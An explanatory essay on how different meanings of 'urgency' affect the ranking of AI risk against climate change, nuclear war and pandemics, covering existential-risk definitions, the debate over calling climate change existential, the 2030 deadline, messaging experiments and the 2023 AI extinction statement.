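# How perceived urgency affects the ranking of AI risk against climate change and other global catastrophic risks

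## What does it mean to call a global risk urgent?

Governments and private foundations that want to prevent global disasters must divide limited money and staff among dangers such as artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Scientists often warn about all four in the same year.

On 27 January 2026, for example, the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe, moved it to 85 seconds before midnight, closer than ever before. In the accompanying statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called for action on all four dangers: talks between the United States and Russia on their arsenals, American incentives for renewable energy, steps to keep AI from helping anyone design pathogens, and talks on the military use of AI. The board did not say which should come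 first. In October, the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* presented health officials with a different list: malicious use of AI, pandemics that could do more harm than COVID-19, wars that destabilise whole regions, and drug-resistant microbes.

A foundation that can afford only one new programme cannot act on both lists. If it chooses the most urgent danger, its choice will depend on what it means by "urgent", because people use the word in several different ways.

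### Global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, though no figure has general agreement. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes and likelihood of human extinction, cites one proposal that would count ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another that requires the death of a tenth of all people. The influenza of 1918 killed between one and five per cent of the people then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Since 2022, the U.S. Code has defined the term without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events severe enough to do significant harm to civilisation worldwide.

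An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and most of the specialist literature uses some form of it.

A nuclear war that killed a fifth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a few generations. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, which would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity lived on. The impact of an asteroid about three kilometres across could cause extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such an impact happens about once in ten million years.

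American law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. It counts only human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship falls outside it. Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote their assessment to help the government meet a requirement of the same law, but they chose a wider reading and looked at well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths.

How much these distinctions matter depends on one's view of future generations. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the war with survivors. He saw it between the two wars, because only extinction also removes everyone who might have lived over the next billion years. Greaves points out that this judgement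 rests on contested ethics, and that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on some views of what people owe to those not yet born. A funder who agrees with Parfit will spend more on dangers that could kill everyone than one who thinks mainly of people now alive, even if they agree on every probability.

The vocabulary is even looser outside the specialist literature. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", but had to discard whole groups as irrelevant, including some that used "existential risk" for an individual's illness.

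### Five meanings of "urgent"

When someone calls a risk urgent, they may mean that it is likely, that it would do enormous damage, that the damage will come soon, that the chance to prevent it will soon be gone, or that people feel strongly about it. A risk can have any one of these features without the others.

Risk assessments usually consider probability and severity. Bostrom characterises the seriousness of a risk by its probability, how many people it would affect and how badly. He does not include when the disaster would happen, and he also assumes, for simplicity, that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it. A large asteroid would score as high as any risk on severity and very low on probability, but a government could not work out from those scores whether to act this year or in 2040.

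The urgency of a global risk depends on when the harm arrives and when prevention stops being possible, and these dates can be very far apart. *Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019), an article on abrupt and irreversible changes in the climate, defines an emergency as a high risk combined with high urgency. Urgency here depends on how long people need to respond compared with how long they have left to avoid the bad outcome. If the response takes longer than the time left, people have lost control. The article's clearest case is ice sheets. Part of West Antarctica may already be in irreversible retreat, and its collapse could bring down the rest of the ice sheet and raise the sea by about three metres over centuries to millennia. Reaching net zero emissions takes at least thirty years, while the time left to prevent tipping may be close to nothing. Decisions that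 could prevent this harm may therefore already be overdue, even though most of it will fall on people born long after 2100.

But on this measure, urgency grows without limit as the time left shrinks towards zero, even though a remedy that comes too late does no good. Lenton and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that people can still influence how fast the ice is lost. At 1.5°C of warming the loss could take ten thousand years; above 2°C it could take less than a thousand. Even if it is too late to prevent the collapse, it is still well worth acting quickly to slow it, because a slower rise in sea level leaves more time to resettle people from low-lying coasts.

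Perceived urgency, meaning how pressing a threat feels to the people judging it, is a separate matter. The Doomsday Clock targets it directly, with imagery of apocalypse and a countdown that its creators chose to convey danger. Lerner (2026), writing for the University of Chicago, describes the clock as representing how much time humanity has left, but 85 seconds to midnight does not convert into months or years, and the single reading covers nuclear weapons, climate change, pathogens and AI together. The board moved the hands forward by four seconds because it judged that the year had gone badly. That judgement may well be right, but a funder cannot use it to tell which danger leaves the least time to act.

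### Urgency as the cost of delay

For deciding what to do first, the most useful meaning concerns delay. Urgency in this sense is how much of the good that action could do disappears if people put the action off. The window for action is the period in which a given measure can still prevent or reduce a harm. Probability and severity determine how much good there is to lose, and the window determines how quickly delay loses it. (How to combine them in a ranking is a harder problem.)

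Carbon dioxide shows how a distant harm can be urgent. Science Feedback's *Cutting emissions today limits future climate impacts* reports that, according to models, between 20 and 60 per cent of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels stays in the air for thousands of years. It also cites research finding that the resulting climate change would barely reverse in the thousand years after emissions stopped. Current models indicate that the temperature would roughly stop rising once net emissions reached zero, so past emissions have mostly not fixed decades of further warming, though people sometimes assume they have. But the temperature would not fall back, so the harm from delay lasts. Unless somebody later removes the carbon from the air, a tonne emitted this year will add to the warmth that people live with in 2400, and a government that waits until next year to start cutting emissions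 loses the chance to avoid this year's share.

According to the central estimate in Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), a yearly scientific update, the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 and still hold warming to 1.5°C. At the present rate, that allowance will last about three years. After that, the 1.5°C target will be out of reach, but it may still be possible to stay below 2°C or 2.5°C. A claim that time is running out can therefore be true of a particular target but not of climate change as a whole.

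A harm can also be close but not urgent, for example when nobody can do anything about it. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so even if geologists expected an eruption next year, postponing attempts to prevent it would do no harm. Planning an evacuation would still be urgent, because warning people and moving them saves lives.

The other reason is that later action would work just as well. Suppose astronomers found that an asteroid thirty metres across, big enough to devastate a city, would hit a particular town in three years. The harm is near and certain, but if the town can empty in a month, an evacuation order would do as much good in the third year as it would today. Deflecting the asteroid would require a much earlier start. The same risk can therefore call for both urgent and non-urgent measures, so urgency describes a measure more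 than a risk.

### How the four risks unfold in time

Climate change builds up slowly. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster and colleagues (2026) put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by about 0.27°C per decade. Every year of emissions makes the outcome somewhat worse, but no single year decides it, so the harm from delay grows fairly steadily. Tipping points complicate this, because they could make some of the damage abrupt and nobody knows exactly where they lie. Countries also need decades to replace their energy systems, so people have to make decisions about the late-century climate long before anyone lives in it. Willis and colleagues call near-term temperature predictions robust but see more uncertainty in the later decades.

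Nuclear war could happen in any year in which nuclear arsenals exist, and a year without war does not reduce the risk in later years. The risk can also change quickly, because it depends on the decisions of a few leaders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted three conflicts in 2025 that could have escalated: Russia's war in Ukraine, 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June. For many measures, such as smaller arsenals or better communication between rivals, a year's delay means losing a year of protection but leaves the rest of the benefit intact. Other measures have deadlines. When the Bulletin published its statement, New START, the last major treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, was about to expire, and keeping an existing limit is presumably easier than negotiating a new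 one. Stocks of food and medicine also have a deadline, because they help only if they exist before a war, but nobody knows when that deadline is.

Pandemics come at irregular intervals and cases can multiply within weeks, so the capacity to produce vaccines quickly has to exist before anyone knows when it will be needed. Delay does no visible harm in most years and great harm in a few. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, and little evidence either way about a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. Time also helps people, because advances in science improve their ability to manage an outbreak. But with some possible organisms, there would be no chance to learn from a first outbreak. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create "mirror life", cells built from mirror images of the molecules in existing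 organisms, because such cells could escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. Rules against making them are most useful before the first laboratory succeeds.

The danger from AI depends on which systems companies and governments build, when they build them and what they allow those systems to do. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, and in 2024 they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of it. The harms they consider range from AI making nuclear war or pandemics worse to people losing power over their own affairs. Some of the safeguards they list, such as a pause until developers have safety protocols, have to be in place before a dangerous system exists. Others, such as withdrawing a system after bad results, assume that people can still withdraw it. The time left to act therefore depends on a date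 that nobody knows and that people partly choose. If systems capable of such harm are two years away, a law that takes three years to pass will come too late, but if they are thirty years away, legislators could wait until they better understand what they are regulating. Two people can agree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and still disagree about its urgency because they expect dangerous systems at different times.

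## Are climate change and other global problems existential threats, and does it help to say so?

People who call climate change an existential threat may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that a particular state or community will cease to exist, for example because the sea covers an island. A stronger claim is that civilisation will collapse, so that the institutions, trade and farming that keep most people alive stop working. The strongest is that humans will go extinct. Only extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, would count as an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

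Speakers who call climate change "existential" seldom say which meaning they intend. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) examines who uses the word and how. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called climate change a matter of survival in 2020, and Joe Biden called it the "existential crisis of our time" in 2021. Leaders of small island states had used such language for much longer. Young activists in movements such as Extinction Rebellion also speak of collapse, though Huggel and colleagues think they are mostly demanding a fundamental change in society and the economy. In public debate, "existential" tends to cover whatever the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, would rate as a high or very high risk.

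This is existential framing, which means publicly presenting a problem as a threat to survival, whether or not it is likely to cause extinction. It raises the factual question of which of the three claims are true and the practical question of how the framing affects the people who hear it.

### States and communities that could disappear

The first claim has the best support. The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts uses the word "existential" mainly for sea-level rise on small islands and low coasts, losses that no adaptation can prevent, and the effects of relocation on people's identity and citizenship. An earlier IPCC report found that rising seas, storm surges, salt in the soil, heat and drought could together force some islanders to move this century.

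Huggel and colleagues would still call cases like these existential, provided that the speaker specifies whether the threat is to the existence of a person, a community, a state or humanity. A flood could then be existential for a German village but not for Germany. Some Indigenous people in the Andes have said that their community would no longer exist if the glaciers disappeared. But so broad a definition covers both one person's death in a heatwave and human extinction, so a funder who hears the word still has to ask how many people are involved.

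The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, used the word in more than one of these senses in its July 2025 advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The judges noted that some of the states before them feared for their existence. They then listed floods, heat-related illness, water shortages and the loss of species, and concluded that these show the "urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". Near the end they went further, in a passage quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, and called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions" that imperils all forms of life.

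The judges said they relied primarily on IPCC reports for the science, but the IPCC does not say that climate change endangers all forms of life. Nobody had asked the court how likely extinction is. The opinion is strong evidence that the existential framing is now used at the highest level of international law, but it adds nothing to scientific knowledge about human survival.

The judges were more precise about small islands. Several governments had argued that a state should continue to exist in law even if it lost all its territory. The judges answered that a state does not necessarily lose its statehood when it loses one of its constituent elements. They also found that the law of the sea does not require states to redraw their maritime boundaries as coasts recede. A country such as Tuvalu might therefore keep its seat at the United Nations and its fishing grounds after its last inhabitants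 had left. This would matter a lot to its people, though they would still have lost the place itself.

### How much warming to expect

The stronger claims depend partly on how hot the world gets. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme reported that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Warming would be 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

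A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put the figure for pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, a co-author of the new report told reporters that the increase came from the United States' formal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and from upward revisions of past emissions. The increase does not mean that the climate is reacting worse than expected.

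These are central estimates, and the risk of catastrophe lies mostly in the hotter part of the range. Scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the IPCC's best estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 3°C, with an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. Even if emissions follow the expected path exactly, warming could therefore be well above 2.8°C.

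### Could climate change bring down civilisation?

*Climate Endgame* is the best-known argument for taking seriously the possibility that climate change is an existential threat. Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten co-authors published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gave no estimate of how likely a collapse is, arguing that researchers have studied the worst cases too little for anyone to know, and that this is a reason to study them more.

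Their thresholds differ from the usual ones. They define a global catastrophe as the death of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption to systems such as the food supply. They call the loss of a tenth a "decimation", though many researchers would already call it a global catastrophe. Societal collapse means that states fail or fragment, with damage that is fairly quick, large and lasting.

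Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern. Climate change contributed to the fall or transformation of many earlier societies and to all five mass extinctions of the past half-billion years. Warming could also trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain many systems at once, causing failures to spread from one to the next, as in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Finally, it could leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They call this a latent risk because it stays harmless until something else goes wrong.

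People would die mainly from hunger, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals. Food shortages might start a chain of these harms. In a study that Kemp and colleagues cite, four regions grow 87 per cent of the maize, and the chance that production falls by more than a tenth in any year is 7 per cent at 2°C of warming and 86 per cent at 4°C. A bad harvest raises prices, governments ban exports to protect their own people, and importing countries that were already unstable face riots or worse. Each step has happened before on a smaller scale, but nobody has modelled whether the steps could continue until a quarter of humanity had died.

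Two months later the same journal printed a reply. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such scenarios deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. They found that roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts were of the two highest emission scenarios, which most experts now consider implausible. They also criticized *Climate Endgame* for relying on such a scenario. Kemp and colleagues had projected that about two billion people would live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today, using a scenario in which the world of 2100 runs largely on coal and has no climate policy.

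Burgess and colleagues preferred a middle scenario, with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Economists estimate that this much warming would cause damage equal to about 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100. Even in a pessimistic future, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then, so the world would be seriously harmed but still richer than today, and would not have collapsed.

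In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that their critics had confused high warming with catastrophe. They conceded that very high emissions look unlikely, but argued that strong feedbacks could produce the same temperatures and that a fragile society might break down at lower ones. They named five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. They calculated that even if each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5 per cent.

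The arithmetic behind the 5 per cent figure is right (0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95), but it assumes that a failure in any single layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. That is hard to believe for some layers, since high emissions do no harm unless the climate responds to them, and a fragile society does not collapse without a shock. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail together, and the failures were independent, the same 1 per cent figures would give a chance of one in ten billion. The true chance must lie in between, because the layers affect one another and some combinations of failures are probably sufficient. The calculation shows that small risks can add up along a chain, but the 1 per cent was only an illustration, so 5 per cent is not a usable estimate.

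Kemp and colleagues have the stronger argument about the economic models. The models that project a loss of 2 to 15 per cent of output omit wars, failing states and financial crises, so they cannot show that these will not happen. Health research has a similar gap. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 discussed the more extreme effects or knock-on dangers such as famine and conflict. Critics can fairly reply that a gap in the models is not evidence of a disaster either. Kemp and colleagues themselves describe the link between climate and conflict as complicated, and strongest where ethnic tensions already exist.

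Some climate scientists go well beyond saying "we do not know". In November 2025 Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said that a world at 2.6°C, the warming it is now heading for, "means global disaster". In Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025), he predicts that this much warming would probably trigger the collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep Europe mild and end farming across the continent. That is close to a claim about civilisation. The IPCC was more cautious in 2021. It expected the currents to weaken but judged, with medium confidence, that they would not collapse before 2100. Later studies have made many oceanographers more worried, but Hare's forecast still combines several uncertain steps in a sentence that sounds certain.

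Sceptics suspect that the threshold for climate catastrophe has shifted. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Stopped Being a Climate Catastrophist* argues that as emission forecasts fell, scientists and campaigners lowered it from five degrees of warming to three instead of becoming less worried. The article also points out that deaths per head from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of at least 25 over the past century. But new evidence can explain the lower threshold. The IPCC's 2014 assessment rated two of its five broad "reasons for concern" as very high somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C, and its latest rated all five that way because researchers had found more harm at lower temperatures. The fall in deaths is real and owes much to wealth and weather warnings, but the disasters of the past century did not include a simultaneous failure of several harvests, so the trend can't show how deadly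 one would be.

### Why extinction looks very unlikely

Extinction requires much more than collapse. Either everyone has to die, including people in cool places with stored food, or the survivors have to dwindle until none are left.

Heat is the most direct way climate change kills. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, a measure that combines heat and humidity, the body can no longer cool itself, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die after some hours. Medium to high emissions could push parts of South and Southwest Asia past this limit. According to research that Huggel and colleagues cite, it would take more than 7°C of warming, or even 10°C, to make large parts of the world uninhabitable. Even then, places like northern Canada and Patagonia would remain habitable, and that much warming is several times what UNEP expects this century.

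Two analyses from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out where money and effort do the most good, conclude that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued in its profile of the problem that climate change adds to extinction risk mainly by making wars, pandemics and other threats worse. In his 2022 report *Climate Change & Longtermism*, the researcher John Halstead tried to construct ways in which warming alone could end humanity and found none with more than a tiny probability. Humans have lived through ice ages and in deserts, and mammals flourished in climates much hotter than any that UNEP projects. The philosopher Toby Ord is somewhat more worried, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in a thousand over a century.

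Kemp and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, because they worry about combinations of disasters and do not claim that heat would kill everybody. For example, the survivors of a nuclear war might have to restart farming in an unstable climate. They could struggle even if Canada stayed habitable, because organisation and seed would be as much of a problem as temperature. Kemp and colleagues also mention more exotic possibilities, such as the breakup of a type of low cloud at very high levels of carbon dioxide, which adds about 8°C in simulations, but they call effects of this kind largely speculative.

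The two sides also disagree about whether climate science tends to understate or overstate its findings. Kemp and colleagues think that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Others see no such pattern, citing research on publication bias that has found that the abstracts of climate papers report larger effects than the main text does, especially in leading journals.

If most of the extinction risk from climate change comes from its effects on war or disease, climate change is best described as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without directly causing one. A funder who cares only about extinction would then compare spending a million dollars on cutting emissions with spending a million on preventing nuclear war, and 80,000 Hours thinks the second will usually do more. A funder who also cares about the people heat, floods and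 hunger will kill this century has good reason to fund climate work regardless of the extinction risk.

### How 2030 became a deadline

Climate campaigners have often attached a date to the threat. The most famous, 2030, began as a technical finding in the IPCC's October 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. In the model scenarios that met this limit with little or no overshoot (a temporary rise above it), net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reached zero around 2050.

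This is a conditional statement about a set of scenarios. On the day of publication, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that the world had twelve years to limit a climate change catastrophe. Three months later the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt the world would end in twelve years unless somebody dealt with the problem. She later said that nobody should take this literally, but by then people were repeating the number without the 1.5°C target or the scenarios, and treating the deadline for cutting emissions by almost half as the date the world would end. During 2019 the British Parliament and hundreds of local councils declared climate emergencies.

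Scientists know of no abrupt change in the physical climate that would occur in 2030 or at 1.5°C. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues warned that the 2030 deadline would pass without the world ending. Some people would then conclude that scientists had raised a false alarm, and others that it was too late to do anything, while governments might try drastic measures such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. They asked the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

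Their worry about drastic measures was reasonable, because the particles would have to stay in the air. If a war or an economic crisis interrupted the spraying, the warming that the particles had masked would return abruptly. Kemp and colleagues regard this as probably the largest danger of the method. A government panicking over a missed deadline is in a poor position to weigh that danger.

The deadline has in effect passed four years early. Debra Roberts, a lead author of UNEP's September 2026 report on overshoot, said that exceeding 1.5°C is now unavoidable. According to Health Policy Watch, staying within the carbon budget would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031. UNEP's October report put total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024.

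It is hard to know how to announce this. In November 2025 Hare was still saying that the world was "running out of time" to avoid a dangerous overshoot. Ten months later his institute, Climate Analytics, called the breach inevitable and criticised how UNEP had broken the news. Its response, *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), warned of one of the reactions that Asayama and colleagues feared, and complained that UNEP had described the problem at length but said little about phasing out fossil fuels. Other organisations stressed that the damage is partly reversible. The World Resources Institute's *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026) pointed out that temperatures can still come back down if countries cut emissions sharply and remove carbon from the air.

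UNEP itself has replaced the old target with one that is harder to sum up in a slogan. On the best path in its October report, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030, where current pledges would deliver 5 to 8 per cent, and by 45 per cent by 2035, where pledges would deliver 11 to 15 per cent. Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and storing it permanently, and UNEP doubts that this can be done on such a scale.

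The same report contains a better way to express urgency. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Unlike a deadline, this will be as true in 2031 as it is now. But people notice deadlines. Kemp and colleagues credit the 2018 report with a groundswell of public concern, and a figure of 0.1°C per five years seems unlikely to bring people out to protest. Nobody can know yet whether the missed target will now produce apathy.

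### Bill Gates and the "doomsday view"

Gates (2025) published *Three tough truths about climate* in October, shortly before that year's UN climate summit in Brazil. Gates, who had invested billions in clean energy, rejected what he called a doomsday view, in which climate change soon "will decimate civilization" and nothing matters more than limiting the rise in temperature. He wrote that climate change will do serious harm, above all to the poor, but will not lead to humanity's demise, and that people will be able to live and thrive in most places.

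Gates also argued that poverty and disease are bigger problems for most poor people than climate change, and that the money to help them is shrinking. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25 per cent less to spend over the next five years than over the last five. Gates wants donors to treat each problem in proportion to the suffering it causes. He also cited a study by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, in which projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half after accounting for the expected economic growth of poor countries. On this view, growth and health care would also reduce the harm from climate change.

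Worland (2025), writing in *TIME*, said the memo caused a firestorm. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner accused Gates of attacking a straw man, since hardly any serious person holds that nothing matters more than the temperature, though Wagner thinks little else matters more. Deccan Herald (2025) noted that the memo leaves out tipping points such as the loss of ice sheets, which Gates had discussed in earlier years. This omission matters because most of the case for catastrophe depends on tipping points.

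Climate scientists disagreed about Gates's memo. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said Gates had it backwards, because no threat to developing countries is greater than the climate crisis. Kristie Ebi, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, agreed with Gates that the UN negotiations should focus on health and well-being, but thought he was wrong to assume that clean technology would spread quickly while everything else stayed the same. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-wrote the 2019 warning about deadlines, welcomed the memo. His *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'* (Hulme, 2025) restates its first point in his own terms, calling climate change a real risk, but a relative one and "not existential". Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton feared that opponents of climate policy would misuse the memo, and within a day or so President Trump had announced that Gates had admitted to being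 completely wrong.

Gates has good reason to reject the forecast that climate change will destroy civilisation in a few decades, since the evidence does not support it. But his conclusion about money needs further argument. A problem can fall well short of ending civilisation and still deserve more money than it gets, and Gates writes that every tenth of a degree of avoided warming is hugely beneficial. He also does not show that fear of doomsday took money from vaccines. He attributes the shrinking pool of money to aid cuts by rich countries and debt in poor ones.

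He also describes a low-income country that banned synthetic fertilisers to cut its emissions and ended up short of food. This is presumably Sri Lanka, which Burgess and colleagues also use as a warning, though they say the government was worried about pollution. The ban was certainly rash, but it is weaker evidence that climate alarm leads to rash policy if those who cite it disagree about whether climate was the reason.

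### What alarming messages do to an audience

Politicians and campaigners who use existential language presumably hope it will move people to act. Experimenters have tested whether it does by changing either a single word or the whole message.

Changing the term used for climate change has very little effect on people's concern or willingness to act. Danielle Goldwert and colleagues (2024) asked 6,132 people in 63 countries how willing they were to act, using one of ten terms, among them "climate change", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "global boiling". Willingness was high, at about 74 per cent, regardless of the term. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) gave 5,137 Americans one of five terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" produced no more concern or sense of urgency than "climate change", which more people knew.

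Whole messages can have an effect, but it depends on what the experimenters measure. The largest test so far, published by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, compared eleven ways of changing people's minds among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a gloomy text about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. It increased people's stated willingness to share climate information by 12 per cent, more than any other method, but it was not the best on any other measure. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6 per cent, when participants wrote a letter to a child of the future. Participants could also do a dull number-checking task to have real trees planted. None of the eleven methods increased the number of trees planted, and several reduced it.

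Dire messages can also backfire with some audiences. In a 2011 experiment, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 American students a news article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the version that ended in disaster. The sample was small, and the result may not hold for other groups. Kemp and colleagues, who want more public attention to worst cases, concede that the evidence on hopeful and fearful messages is mixed, even when researchers pool many studies.

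Burgess and colleagues add that calling climate change an existential threat may cause distress. In an international survey of young people, 45 per cent said that their thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 40 per cent were hesitant to have children. The survey cannot separate the effects of frightening messages, frightening weather and apparent government inaction. But if the fear comes from a belief that humanity is about to die out, accurate information would relieve some of it.

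All of these experiments measure only what one person does a few minutes after reading one text. Alarm may work more slowly, by bringing a small number of people into a movement that then puts pressure on a government. A widely shared gloomy post could help such a movement recruit even if the average reader plants no trees. An online experiment would not detect this effect, so the evidence that gloomy messages fail to motivate people is weaker than it looks. However, almost all the evidence that they succeed is historical.

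### Nuclear winter and the loss of species

Kemp and colleagues rely on nuclear winter as their historical case. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other scientists calculated that soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block enough sunlight to make temperatures plunge and harvests fail far from any explosion. Sagan announced the result in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. In a companion paper, biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

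Models of nuclear winter probably strengthened a movement against nuclear weapons that already existed. Kemp and colleagues write that the idea galvanised public concern and efforts at disarmament. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, later said that the models had been a great stimulus to him, and the world's nuclear stockpile began to shrink after 1986. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, and about a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, more than a year before anyone outside a small group had heard of nuclear winter.

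In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that better models of nuclear winter gave a milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn, and they considered the original apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable. Critics went too far when they used this correction to dismiss the whole subject. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, though the result depends on how much soot the fires would produce, which other researchers dispute. The early talk of extinction made it easier to dismiss a danger that was real but fell short of extinction.

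Nuclear winter also differs from climate change in who has to act. Two leaders could sign a treaty within a few years, and each had a personal interest in avoiding the outcome. To stop warming, nearly every country has to rebuild its energy system over decades. A few months of fear may be enough to produce a treaty but far too little to sustain decades of rebuilding.

Biodiversity loss threatens other species with extinction in the literal sense. In 2019 IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species of animals and plants face extinction, many within decades. Speakers easily move from this figure to the idea that humanity is next, but the figure does not measure the danger to humans. People do depend on pollinators, fisheries and soil, and a wide enough loss could cause hunger on a large scale. Scientists know even less about how much an ecosystem can lose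 before it stops feeding people than they do about the worst cases of climate change.

Governments have also missed a deadline on biodiversity. In 2010 they agreed on twenty targets for 2020, and they fully met none of them. The public hardly noticed, and neither widespread despair nor drastic emergency measures followed. In December 2022 governments adopted 23 new targets, most of them for 2030.

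## How did AI come to be described as an emergency, and on what evidence?

Researchers had argued about extinction by AI for years, mostly among themselves. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a 22-word warning that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

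The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI placed it alongside risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war" and did not mention climate change. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained why he chose those two comparisons. He said countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and AI needed the same level of effort. The public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so he wanted governments to set up institutions for AI before it caught them off guard. He gave no reason for leaving out climate change. The words "such as" indicate that the list was not exhaustive, and climate scientists were among the signatories.

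Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* suggested that the statement left out climate change because including it would have annoyed both American political camps or reduced the number of signatories. One commenter added that nuclear weapons and pathogens involve few actors and can cause disaster abruptly, as AI might, while climate change is gradual and involves nearly everyone. These guesses are plausible, but none comes from the organisers, and the omission is not evidence that the signatories ranked AI above climate change. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben why he had signed, given the risk of drawing attention away from his own cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still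 hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

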